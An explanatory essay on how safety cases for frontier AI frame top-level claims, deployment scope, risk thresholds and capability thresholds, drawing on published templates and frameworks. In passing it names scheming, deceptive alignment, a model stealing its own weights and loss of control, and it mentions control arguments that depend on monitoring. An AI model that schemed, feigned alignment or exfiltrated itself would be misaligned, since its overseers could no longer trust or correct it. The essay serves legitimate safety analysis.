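# Top-level claims and deployment scope in safety cases for frontier AI

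## What a safety case claims and the conditions attached to it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The company that builds the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to open a plant or release a product. A reviewer then checks it, and a regulator or a board of directors relies on it when deciding. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal beginning to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to aviation, railways, offshore installations and self-driving cars. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that roughly match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

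The top-level claim of a safety case is the statement that the rest of the document supports. "The system is safe" is too vague, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong. Two developers can both call a system safe enough and mean such different things that evidence for one claim is irrelevant to the other. A usable claim has to name the harm, state how much of it is tolerable, and specify the conditions under which the claim holds.

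### Objectives, scope, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives are the requirements a system must meet to count as safe enough, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster. The scope is the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the system, with which safeguards and for how long. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, expert judgements and records of the developer's procedures. The arguments explain why the evidence gives enough reason to believe that the system meets the objectives. On this account, a top-level claim combines an objective with its scope.

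The objective has to be an outcome, because claims about the product ("the design follows the safety standard") or the process ("we tested the system with the best available methods") can be true of a system that later kills people. Safety cases spread partly because critics objected, after a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, that design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

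Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers. A developer could show that a new model fully complies with the company's framework and still not have a safety case. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to also justify the framework and explain why a model below the listed capability thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way.

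Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. "We looked for problems and found none" may therefore not be enough, depending on how good the search was. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think that most work on frontier AI relies too much on this kind of reasoning. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence for their safety.

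The criticism seems fair, though the remedy may be hard to apply. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that a safety case can only set out reasons for safety that the design already contains. Systems built with machine learning may lack the structure that would supply such reasons. Developers discover much of what a large model can do after training it. They can document their choices of training data and methods, but those choices do not determine the model's behaviour the way a blueprint determines an engine's.

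### Breaking a broad claim into narrower ones

No test result can directly establish that "the system is adequately safe". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous vehicles, call such top claims too vague for evidence to support or refute. Whoever writes a safety case has to break the broad claim into narrower ones until every branch ends in a claim that can be checked.

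Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation from the British consultancy Adelard, shows this work as a tree with evidence at the bottom. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. In CAE, an argument is only the link that explains why the claims or evidence below are enough to establish the claim above. CAE has five standard kinds of link. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the first detailed template of its kind, relies mainly on two of them.

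Decomposition divides a claim into parts. To show that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, a developer could list the important ways in which it might help an attacker and argue that each one is acceptable. This works only if the list is complete, so the author adds a side-claim to that effect. Bloomfield and Rushby write the logic of the step as

(side-claim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ … ∧ subclaim n) ⊃ parent claim

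where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies". If the side-claim is false, the subclaims can all be true and the parent claim can still fail.

The side-claim has to cover total risk as well as completeness. Goemans and colleagues split overall risk into domains such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and note that acceptable risks in each might add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose the tolerable chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year and there are five separate domains, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000. Each domain is within the limit, but the total is roughly 1 in 400, which exceeds it.

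Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent that is easier to examine. Nobody can watch every future attempt to find security holes with an AI system's help, so Goemans and colleagues replace "the system performs poorly at discovering vulnerabilities" with "the system fails a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks". The side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions resemble the real world. Much of the dispute over AI testing is about side-claims like this, whether or not they are written down.

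The template also shows how easily a safety case can omit a step in its reasoning. One of its branches concerns novel cyberattacks, which nobody can list in advance. This branch rests on evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the system offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. Their objection is reasonable, because a response plan supports the claim that the developer would react, but concluding that the risk is acceptable requires further reasoning. Goemans and colleagues themselves acknowledge the concern that harm could arrive faster than anyone could respond.

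The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are "goals", evidence is "solutions", and "strategies" describe the reasoning that links them. GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, so the conditions on a claim can appear beside it in the diagram instead of in its wording.

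### The anatomy of a top-level claim

Wherever the conditions stand, they are part of what the developer is claiming. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* offers a sample claim that a system is adequately safe "during the shut down phase of operation", which commits nobody to anything about the rest of the time. Written out in full, a top-level claim has six slots:

*System S, in context C, during window W, under assumptions A, does not exceed limit L for harm H.*

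An invented driverless taxi service shows what goes into them.

| Slot | The taxi claim |
|---|---|
| System S | 200 taxis running release 7 of the driving software |
| Context C | carrying passengers by day in one city centre, with a remote operator who can stop any car |
| Window W | the twelve months from 1 March |
| Assumptions A | the city reports all roadworks, so that the maps are up to date |
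| Limit L | a probability of 1 in 100 |
| Harm H | a crash that kills anyone, inside or outside the car |

Now change one slot at a time and leave the others alone.

Release 8 of the software may drive better than release 7, but it is a different system. Crash records from release 7 support a claim about release 8 only if somebody justifies the substitution by showing a side-claim, that the two releases behave alike. "The taxi" can also mean several things. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) sets out one argument about a transport service in which the vehicle takes part, and another about the vehicle's life from development to decommissioning.

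If the cars also run at night, the context changes, and the claim covers pedestrians in dark clothing, who were not part of any daytime trial. Removing the remote operator also changes the context, even though the cars and streets stay the same.

A longer window makes the claim harder to meet. If the chance of a fatal crash is 1 in 100 each year, independently of other years, then the chance over three years is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 in 100. The same taxis would break the limit even though they are no more dangerous than before. A limit per year or per kilometre would avoid this problem, but the developer would still have to show that the second and third years resemble the first.

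Dropping the assumption about roadworks makes the claim stronger, because the developer now has to answer for a crash at an unreported building site, which the claim used to exclude. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and it applies to the whole argument beneath it. With enough assumptions, almost any claim is true, but it is of little use to the people on the street.

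The limit can be a comparison instead of a number. Buhl and colleagues mention the common objective that self-driving cars be at least as safe as a human driver. Suppose human drivers making the same trips would have a 1 in 40 chance of a fatal crash over the year, and the taxis have a 1 in 50 chance. The taxis would meet that objective but exceed the fixed limit of 1 in 100.

Finally, replace "kills anyone" with "kills a passenger". A car that protects its occupants well and runs down cyclists could satisfy the new claim.

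Top-level claims for frontier AI can have the same parts, though some published claims state more of them than others. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) include most of them in their definition in *Safety Cases*: the probability that AI systems in a specific setting cause a catastrophe during a deployment window is below an acceptable threshold. They also define the system broadly, to include other software and the people who review flagged outputs. The top goal in the worked example by Feakins and colleagues, "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", names only a system and a harm, and leaves any limit or period to the boxes around it.

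### Four kinds of argument, and who has sketched them

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that could support such a claim into four categories:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Control: the system could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
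- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

The choice of argument affects how much a safety case depends on the deployment context it specifies. If a system is incapable of the harm, it matters little who gets access to it, but a control argument fails as soon as someone removes the monitoring it depends on. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability arguments and move down the list as systems become more powerful.

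Later work usually starts from their paper and the one by Buhl and colleagues, both from 2024. That year, Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), developed the inability argument for cyberattacks. Anthropic also published sketches of components for future safety cases that year, and Balesni and colleagues wrote about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Researchers at the institute have since added a safety case sketch based on control.

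Most of these are illustrations for hypothetical systems. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like their sketch would be sufficient even for near-term systems. The sketches are therefore weak evidence about the safety of any actual model, but much better evidence of what the researchers think a developer should have to claim. Work on real systems has begun in more ordinary settings. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies its templates to an AI tool that evaluates tenders for a government.

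## Overall risk and specific harms

A developer's top-level claim can cover all risks from a system ("this system poses no unacceptable risk") or only one kind of harm ("this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk"). The decision to release a system depends on the overall claim, because a system that is useless to hackers may still help someone make a pathogen. Most detailed safety case sketches for frontier AI support only a claim about one kind of harm. The overall claim is hard to use until someone defines "unacceptable", and a claim about one harm needs some explanation of how it fits with claims about other harms.

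### How much risk is unacceptable

Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for an AI system open to anyone with a free online account. They count the risk as unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% per deployment window as an example of an acceptable threshold for the probability of a catastrophe.

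If the window lasts one year, the limit from Clymer and colleagues is 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times looser than the other limit of 1 in 10 million. Suppose twenty such systems are in use, each just within the limit, and their failures are independent. Under the looser limit, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, in a year and about 18% over ten years. Under the stricter limit, it is about 2 in a million in a year and 2 in 100,000 over ten years.

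The two limits apply to different harms, so the factor of 10,000 between them is not a clean comparison. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet that definition but would not count towards the objective of Buhl and colleagues, while an accident that killed 1,200 people would count towards that objective but might fall short of "thousands" of deaths. Elsewhere in their paper, Buhl and colleagues describe catastrophic risk in terms of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so their objective also covers events well below what they consider catastrophic.

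Neither paper defends its number, which is reasonable because both offer it as an example. For some sense of scale, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists limits that regulators apply in other industries, including two for events that kill 1,000 people.

| Where the limit comes from | Event | Unacceptable yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, one-year window | thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage | 1 in 1,000 |
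| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 |
| Buhl and colleagues | at least 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure from Buhl and colleagues falls between the British and Swiss limits. The one from Clymer and colleagues is ten times looser than the British limit for dangerous cargo. Perhaps the benefits of AI justify the looser limit, but someone has to make that argument. Copying a limit from another industry would not settle which figure is right, because the British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000.

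Both AI limits are also flawed because, on their own, they don't distinguish between catastrophes of different sizes. The category "at least 1,000 deaths" includes human extinction. A system that could fail only by killing all 8 billion people, with a yearly probability just under 10⁻⁷, would meet the objective despite an expected toll of about 800 deaths a year. A system that could fail only by killing exactly 1,000 people, with the same probability, would also meet it, with an expected toll of about one death every 10,000 years.

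Clymer and colleagues want lower probability limits for worse outcomes, and they cite the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk matrix as an example. The matrix combines five levels of likelihood, from "extremely improbable" to "frequent", with five levels of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and some combinations are not allowed. A likelihood that an airline may tolerate for minor damage can therefore be unacceptable for a crash. For AI, Clymer and colleagues suggest that severity levels might range from 10–100 lives lost to "total human disempowerment".

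A risk matrix splits the top-level claim into several, one for each level of severity. Regulators can also draw the limits as a curve showing the highest tolerable frequency of events that kill N or more people. If the curve allows 10⁻⁷ events a year for 1,000 deaths and falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for events that kill a million or more people is 10⁻¹⁰ a year. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators use several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than a single pair, at least for deaths.

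### As low as reasonably practicable

Many regulators prefer two risk limits, with a region in between, to a single line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The operator may stop adding precautions when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds.

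Suppose a regulator adopted those two limits for the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, and a developer estimated that probability at 10⁻⁵ for its system. If only the upper limit applied, the developer could release the system without further safeguards. Under ALARP, it would first have to consider measures such as identity checks, closer monitoring and a smaller group of users, and adopt each one unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

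Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the top-level claim has two parts: the risk is below the upper limit, and the developer has left out no reasonable precaution. Test results cannot establish the second part. A reviewer would want to see which precautions the developer considered, what each would have cost and why it rejected some of them. ALARP thus brings a question about process back into a claim about outcomes, which may be worthwhile when nobody can measure the outcome well.

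Critics say the ALARP principle (as low as reasonably practicable) is vague, causes excessive caution and stifles innovation. Feakins and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for a problem peculiar to advanced AI. Risk assessments combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of the end of humanity seems to be infinite, so even a negligible probability of it would give an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer deploy a system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

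The ALARP principle, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", does not work by itself for extinction risk. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, so no precaution is ever disproportionate. To apply ALARP, someone must first assign a finite value to the loss or set a probability below which no action is required.

### Whether to use a number at all

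Goemans and colleagues keep the top objective in their cyber template qualitative. They argue that nobody can yet reliably check an AI system against a numerical risk limit, so a numerical claim supported by test results would suggest rigour that does not exist. They admit that a qualitative objective leaves a lot of room for interpretation but think it is the most honest option for now.

Estimating the risk is extremely hard, as Koessler and colleagues concede even though they want numerical limits. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. METR, a group that evaluates frontier AI, has drafted a sample company policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. In a note beside the suggested benchmarks, METR warns that the scores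 have no clear relation to the capacity for real-world harm.

A company can set a limit on risk before it can estimate that risk. Koessler and colleagues give a good reason for setting the limit early: a company that has already seen its risk estimate, and has a product waiting, has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate is acceptable. A limit that only rules out "unacceptable" risk does little to prevent this. Numerical limits can also express different risks in the same unit, so a company could notice if it was spending most of its safety budget on the smaller of two risks.

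A company that knows the numerical risk limit also knows which estimate it needs, and may be tempted to skew the estimate to fit. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several experts. For a biological attack, a company could ask separate experts about the idea, the acquisition of materials, and the growth, formulation and release of the agent, so that no single expert controls the result. Whoever chooses the steps and combines the answers still has plenty of influence, so an outside reviewer would need to examine those choices too.

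"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends a compromise in which a company sets a risk threshold, uses it to work out capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. For example, the company might ask how much help with biology a model without safeguards could give before the risk of a mass-casualty attack exceeded the risk threshold, and then test whether the model can give that much help. The risk threshold still informs the decision, but the company should not apply it mechanically while risk estimates are so poor.

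This seems better than leaving the number out. Goemans and colleagues could keep their tests unchanged and still include a numerical risk limit in the top-level claim, as the reason for testing those abilities and not others. The guesswork would then be confined to the step from the risk limit to the capability threshold, where a reviewer could see and challenge it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Jonas Schuett is an author of all three papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI: the cyber template, the paper on risk thresholds and the one by Buhl and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad qualitative objectives, or capability thresholds in place of risk, and later ones to move towards measuring risk directly. However, Koessler and colleagues report that qualitative limits appear to be very uncommon in regulation elsewhere, which makes the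 cyber template's qualitative objective unusual.

### Benefits, and who sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues leave the benefits of AI out of the safety case. They assume that an outside body has already considered the benefits when deciding how much risk is acceptable. Leaving them out keeps the developer from justifying a large risk with an optimistic forecast of the diseases its model will cure. The benefits still affect the limit on risk, which can be looser when the expected benefits are greater.

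Maritime regulators have tried to weigh risk against benefit systematically. They took aviation as their model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They worked out how much benefit to society, measured by company revenue, should outweigh the risk of one death, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would be a good measure for AI, since a fundamental scientific advance may be worth far more to the world than to the company behind it. Any such ratio also leaves out fairness, because the people who gain from a system may not be the people it endangers.

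The arrangement presupposes that an outside body has set limits on acceptable risk, which has not happened in Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limits, although they want companies to start experimenting with them now.

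Until a government acts, the company that writes the safety case also chooses what the case has to prove. Buhl and colleagues respond that reviewers should assess the choice of objective as well as the argument that it is met. This is necessary but awkward for a hired auditor, who can criticise a test's design on technical grounds but has no particular authority to make the political judgement that a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is too high.

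Feakins and colleagues describe the customary process in safety engineering, in which regulators, users and developers decide how much residual risk (the risk that remains after every precaution) they will tolerate. A "risk owner" then accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. This process suits a chemical plant, whose neighbours can attend meetings about the risk, but it is harder to apply to a model that could harm people in countries where the developer has no customers. National governments have a similar problem. The Commons committee notes that most of the firms behind the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

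A government that wants to limit AI risk may still set a limit that a safety case cannot use. Twelve days after the committee published its findings, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told another Commons committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This objective specifies an outcome but no probability. Taken literally, "always" allows no chance of losing control, and no developer could show that its system meets that limit. On a looser reading, the objective still needs to define how much control humans must retain, over which systems, and with what chance of losing it.

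The Code of Practice on general-purpose AI, which accompanies the European Union's AI Act, gives developers a procedure for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. Under METR's sample policy, which is based mainly on the code's third draft, a developer defines an unacceptable "tier" for each kind of risk, compares its model with that tier, adds a safety margin for uncertainty and evaluates its safeguards. It goes ahead only if it deems the risk acceptable. METR provides example wording for the tiers and notes that the code does not prescribe it.

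Most of METR's tiers describe capabilities. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can carry out attacks by itself with the sophistication and scale of a nation state, at no more than the cost of human experts. It reaches the chemical and biological weapons tier if it can give expert-level guidance that "significantly increases" a non-expert's chance of success with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Neither tier specifies a probability of harm, and the second depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. A developer could therefore follow the whole procedure and still decide for itself how much risk to impose on everyone else.

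### One claim for each kind of harm

The top two levels of the cyber template show how a claim about one harm could fit into a claim about all of them. The template places one claim for each risk domain under the overall objective and gives three examples: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); and loss of control. It also includes a side-claim, C1.X, that the list is complete and the total risk is acceptable.

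Goemans and colleagues develop only the cyber branch of the argument, down to particular attacks and the tests for them. They mark the overall objective and the other domains as out of scope, so they try to support only the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed.

A claim about a single type of harm, such as cyberattacks, has advantages. People who understand computer intrusion can judge it without also being experts on biological viruses, and they can use decades of known attacks for comparison. The relevant government information may also be in one department, as Koessler and colleagues point out. The danger is that someone will treat four or five such claims, each marked as satisfied, as permission to release the system.

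Say that a regulator allows a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year in total. A developer prepares separate cases for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and each team arrives at 0.04%. Every team is well under half the limit and might reasonably call its own risk acceptable. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0004)³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

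If three catastrophes each have a 0.04% chance of happening in a given year and are independent, the chance of at least one is about 0.12%, which is over a 0.1% limit. The total would be exactly 0.12% if no two could happen in the same year, and 0.04% if all three always happened together. The sum of the separate risks is therefore the worst case, and a developer that keeps it below 0.1% meets the limit however the risks are connected. An equal split would allow each domain about 0.033%.

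Harms in different domains can share a cause. For example, thieves who stole a model and removed its safeguards could use it for both hacking and weapons development. A shared cause makes the chance of at least one harm lower than the sum of the separate risks suggests, but it makes several harms more likely to occur together. A total that counts catastrophes without regard to their size does not reflect this higher chance of combined harm.

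The calculation also shows a drawback of the template's qualitative objective. Goemans and colleagues need somebody to check that the total risk is tolerable, but judgements of "acceptable" can't be added up the way probabilities can. They expect developers to rely on assessments by third parties, including government authorities, but those parties would also need some way to combine the risks. Even crude upper bounds would help. If every domain team could defend an upper bound of 0.01%, it would be clear that ten domains would use up the whole allowance.

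The American space industry has set such limits both ways. It used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from a blast. To simplify licensing, it replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues observe that the overall allowance stayed about the same, since the three separate limits added up to 90 in a million.

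The two systems can still lead to different outcomes. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other dangers would have failed the old debris limit, but it meets the new combined one. For AI, a combined limit would let a developer offset a higher risk from biology with a very low risk from hacking. Some regulators might welcome that flexibility, while others might want a firm ceiling on biological risk however low the other risks are. Regulators could also set both kinds of limit. For AI systems it classifies as "high-risk", the EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall.

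A combined limit works only if the domains measure harm in the same way. In METR's sample, the chemical and biological weapons tier refers to more than 100 deaths, several cyber scenarios involve at least $10 billion in damage, and one loss-of-control tier is a rough doubling of the pace of AI development. Each may be a sensible warning sign in its own domain, but they can't be added together because they measure different things.

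The other half of C1.X, the claim that the list of domains is complete, is at least as hard to support. METR has a category for harmful manipulation, which is not among the three examples in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues say their examples are not exhaustive, but a developer might fill in only those. The boundaries between domains can also be unclear. METR puts a model that steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under cyberattacks, although it would fit equally well under loss of control, so two teams could each assume the other was covering it. METR also excludes radiological weapons from its CBRN tier because it expects them to kill few people. That may be reasonable, but a board member who read only the heading would not know about the exclusion.

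Goemans and colleagues mention two methods engineers use to find what they have overlooked. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they start from the losses they want to prevent and look for unsafe instructions or missing feedback that could lead to them. Both methods work best on systems with well-understood parts and a specific purpose, and a general-purpose model has neither.

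Clymer and colleagues reduce the burden by listing concrete outcomes instead of broad domains. One of their examples is that the model's weights will not leave the server. Weights leaving the server would be a step toward many harms rather than a harm in itself, so preventing it also blocks some routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. The list needs other entries because people could still do damage through ordinary use of the system. Clymer and colleagues also allow for assigning a probability to each claim and combining these into an estimate of the total risk.

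Their other proposal is a "risk case", in which an independent group argues that the system is dangerous while the developer argues that it is safe. They want it because reviewers may not notice what a safety case leaves out. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the original idea was to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but the hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues describe with approval, only tracks hazards that somebody has already found. A developer still needs people whose job is to find the missing ones, whether or not the document they write is called a risk case.

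### Starting from hazards

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues think the existing sketches for frontier AI cover too little of the system's life and are inconsistent about what counts as a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Safety engineers start by describing the system and searching for its hazards. They base the safety argument on that search and maintain that argument until the system goes out of service. The frontier AI sketches mostly start with a catastrophe and then assess whether a finished model could cause it.

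An AI system with a badly specified goal could be considered a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and it is unclear who decides. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them, might harm people psychologically without ever causing a catastrophe.

The complaint matters even to someone who cares only about very large harms. Suppose a fault causes $50 million in damage on each of 100 occasions. The total is $5 billion, but no single event is large enough to count as a catastrophe, so the developer could truthfully claim that its system had caused none. An engineer who had recorded the fault on the first occasion would have had a chance to prevent the other 99 events.

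In their own case study, Feakins and colleagues start from a similar top-level goal, that the system has no catastrophic impact. They then divide the argument between two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, a system appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, they look for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every stage.

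The treatment of CBRN risk illustrates the method. The model learns dangerous knowledge from its training data, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of that knowledge. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to behave acceptably. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment to reduce the remaining harmful answers. Finally, the risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that human feedback may make the model more sycophantic.

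This covers a developer's responsibilities more fully than a set of tests on a finished model, but it still faces the problem of completeness. Feakins and colleagues call their two events "two of many", and two branches cannot support a goal that rules out every catastrophic impact. Anyone finishing the case would need the same assurance that Goemans and colleagues put into C1.X.

The case study also uses its own terms loosely. Feakins and colleagues define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, but a capability is not an event. The distinction matters when quantifying risk, because a risk limit caps the probability of an event, such as an attack carried out with the model's help.

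The best defence of sketches that take one domain at a time is that they can accommodate the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, who themselves divide their argument by type of danger before dividing it by stage. A cyber case could do the same, covering the choice of training data as well as the tests and monitoring. Their criticism is right about what most sketches include for each domain, but it gives no reason to stop dividing cases by domain. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues also thought that a safety case for all the risks of a frontier model was not yet feasible, and a cyber case that experts can scrutinise is more useful than a full case that nobody can complete.

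Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute for a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because the stages of development affect one another. Risk domains also affect one another. In their example, a team responsible only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk might accept a more sycophantic model in return for fewer dangerous answers. This would create a new problem for the team responsible for manipulation, and the developer may not have assigned anyone to that role. This is a good reason to put one person in charge of the overall claim from the beginning, even while most branches of the argument supporting it are empty.

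## Claims that a system lacks a dangerous capability

Nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model directly, so developers usually claim that the model lacks some dangerous ability. For example, a developer might claim that "this model cannot break into well-defended computers by itself" rather than that "this model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophic cyberattack this year". The developer can test the capability claim before release, but no test of the model can show whether it is a good substitute for the risk claim.

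### The premise that connects capability to risk

Written out, the argument has three lines:

1. The system is below capability threshold K.
2. Any system below K is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.
3. Therefore, this system is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

Test results support line 1. Line 2 is a bridging premise, which connects what the system can do to how much harm it will cause. A developer that shows only that it followed its own safety framework assumes line 2 without arguing for it. Buhl and colleagues think a good framework should already justify its thresholds, and that writing safety cases would prompt developers to state that justification explicitly.

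The bridging premise can easily be false, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy for risk". Some regulators use a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model, but Koessler and colleagues would use that only to select models for closer scrutiny.

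A recommended way to set a capability threshold is to derive it from a limit on risk. The company maps how a model's abilities could lead to the harm and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an amateur hacker blacks out a region, and the company expects 200 amateurs a year to make a serious attempt with the model's help. To stay within the limit, each amateur can have at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. The company asks experts what a model would need to be able to do to give an amateur that chance, and sets the threshold there.

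Now suppose that 2,000 amateurs try. The chance of a blackout rises to about 1 in 100 per year, ten times the limit, even though the model is no more capable than before and still below the threshold. Such changes do happen. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. A company that had based a threshold on the number of attackers in the spring would have had to recalculate it by the winter.

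Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. They worry that this makes thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model and defences may improve. It could also make thresholds too loose, because a company that looks only for abilities that could cause a disaster in one go may overlook a modest ability that thousands of people use.

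OpenAI's documents show how much an argument can depend on the bridging premise. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers much smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet the two frameworks define their top cyber threshold in almost the same words.

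Staying below that threshold might keep the chance of a $200 billion attack acceptably low without doing the same for a $1 billion attack, which presumably takes less skill. The lower cyber threshold, which is also similar in both documents, may protect people from the smaller attacks. Either way, OpenAI needs two bridging arguments, one for each definition of harm.

### From cyber risk to a test score

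The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues takes several steps to get from a claim about risk to a number that a tester can record. Each row of the table replaces the claim in the row above with a narrower one, and the right-hand column gives what must be true for the replacement to be valid.

| Claim | What the step assumes |
|---|---|
| The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | (starting point) |
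| Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose unacceptable risk | Every attack is one or the other |
| The system cannot help particular attackers do particular kinds of damage | The list includes the easiest ways to do serious harm, and a system that fails at those would fail at harder ones |
| The system stays below set scores on two suites of hacking tasks | The tasks resemble real attacks, and the scores mark a real difference in skill |
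| It stays below those scores in each test set-up | The set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the system |
| The recorded scores are below the limits | The testers got as much out of the system as an attacker could |

Goemans and colleagues treat the assumption about conventional and novel attacks as logically true because the two are opposites, but their definitions leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and "currently observed", while a novel one uses AI for "currently unknown methods of attack". A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has tried fits neither definition. Defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional would close the gap, but more of the safety case would then depend on the novel branch, where the developer relies on monitoring after release instead of tests before it.

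For conventional attacks, each of the template's risk models combines an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers fall into seven tiers, from a "non-technical novice", such as a disgruntled office worker, to a well-resourced nation state that can spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The worked example concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has some technical skill, little or no knowledge of security, and up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has the same money and time but more skill, with one to three years of professional experience.

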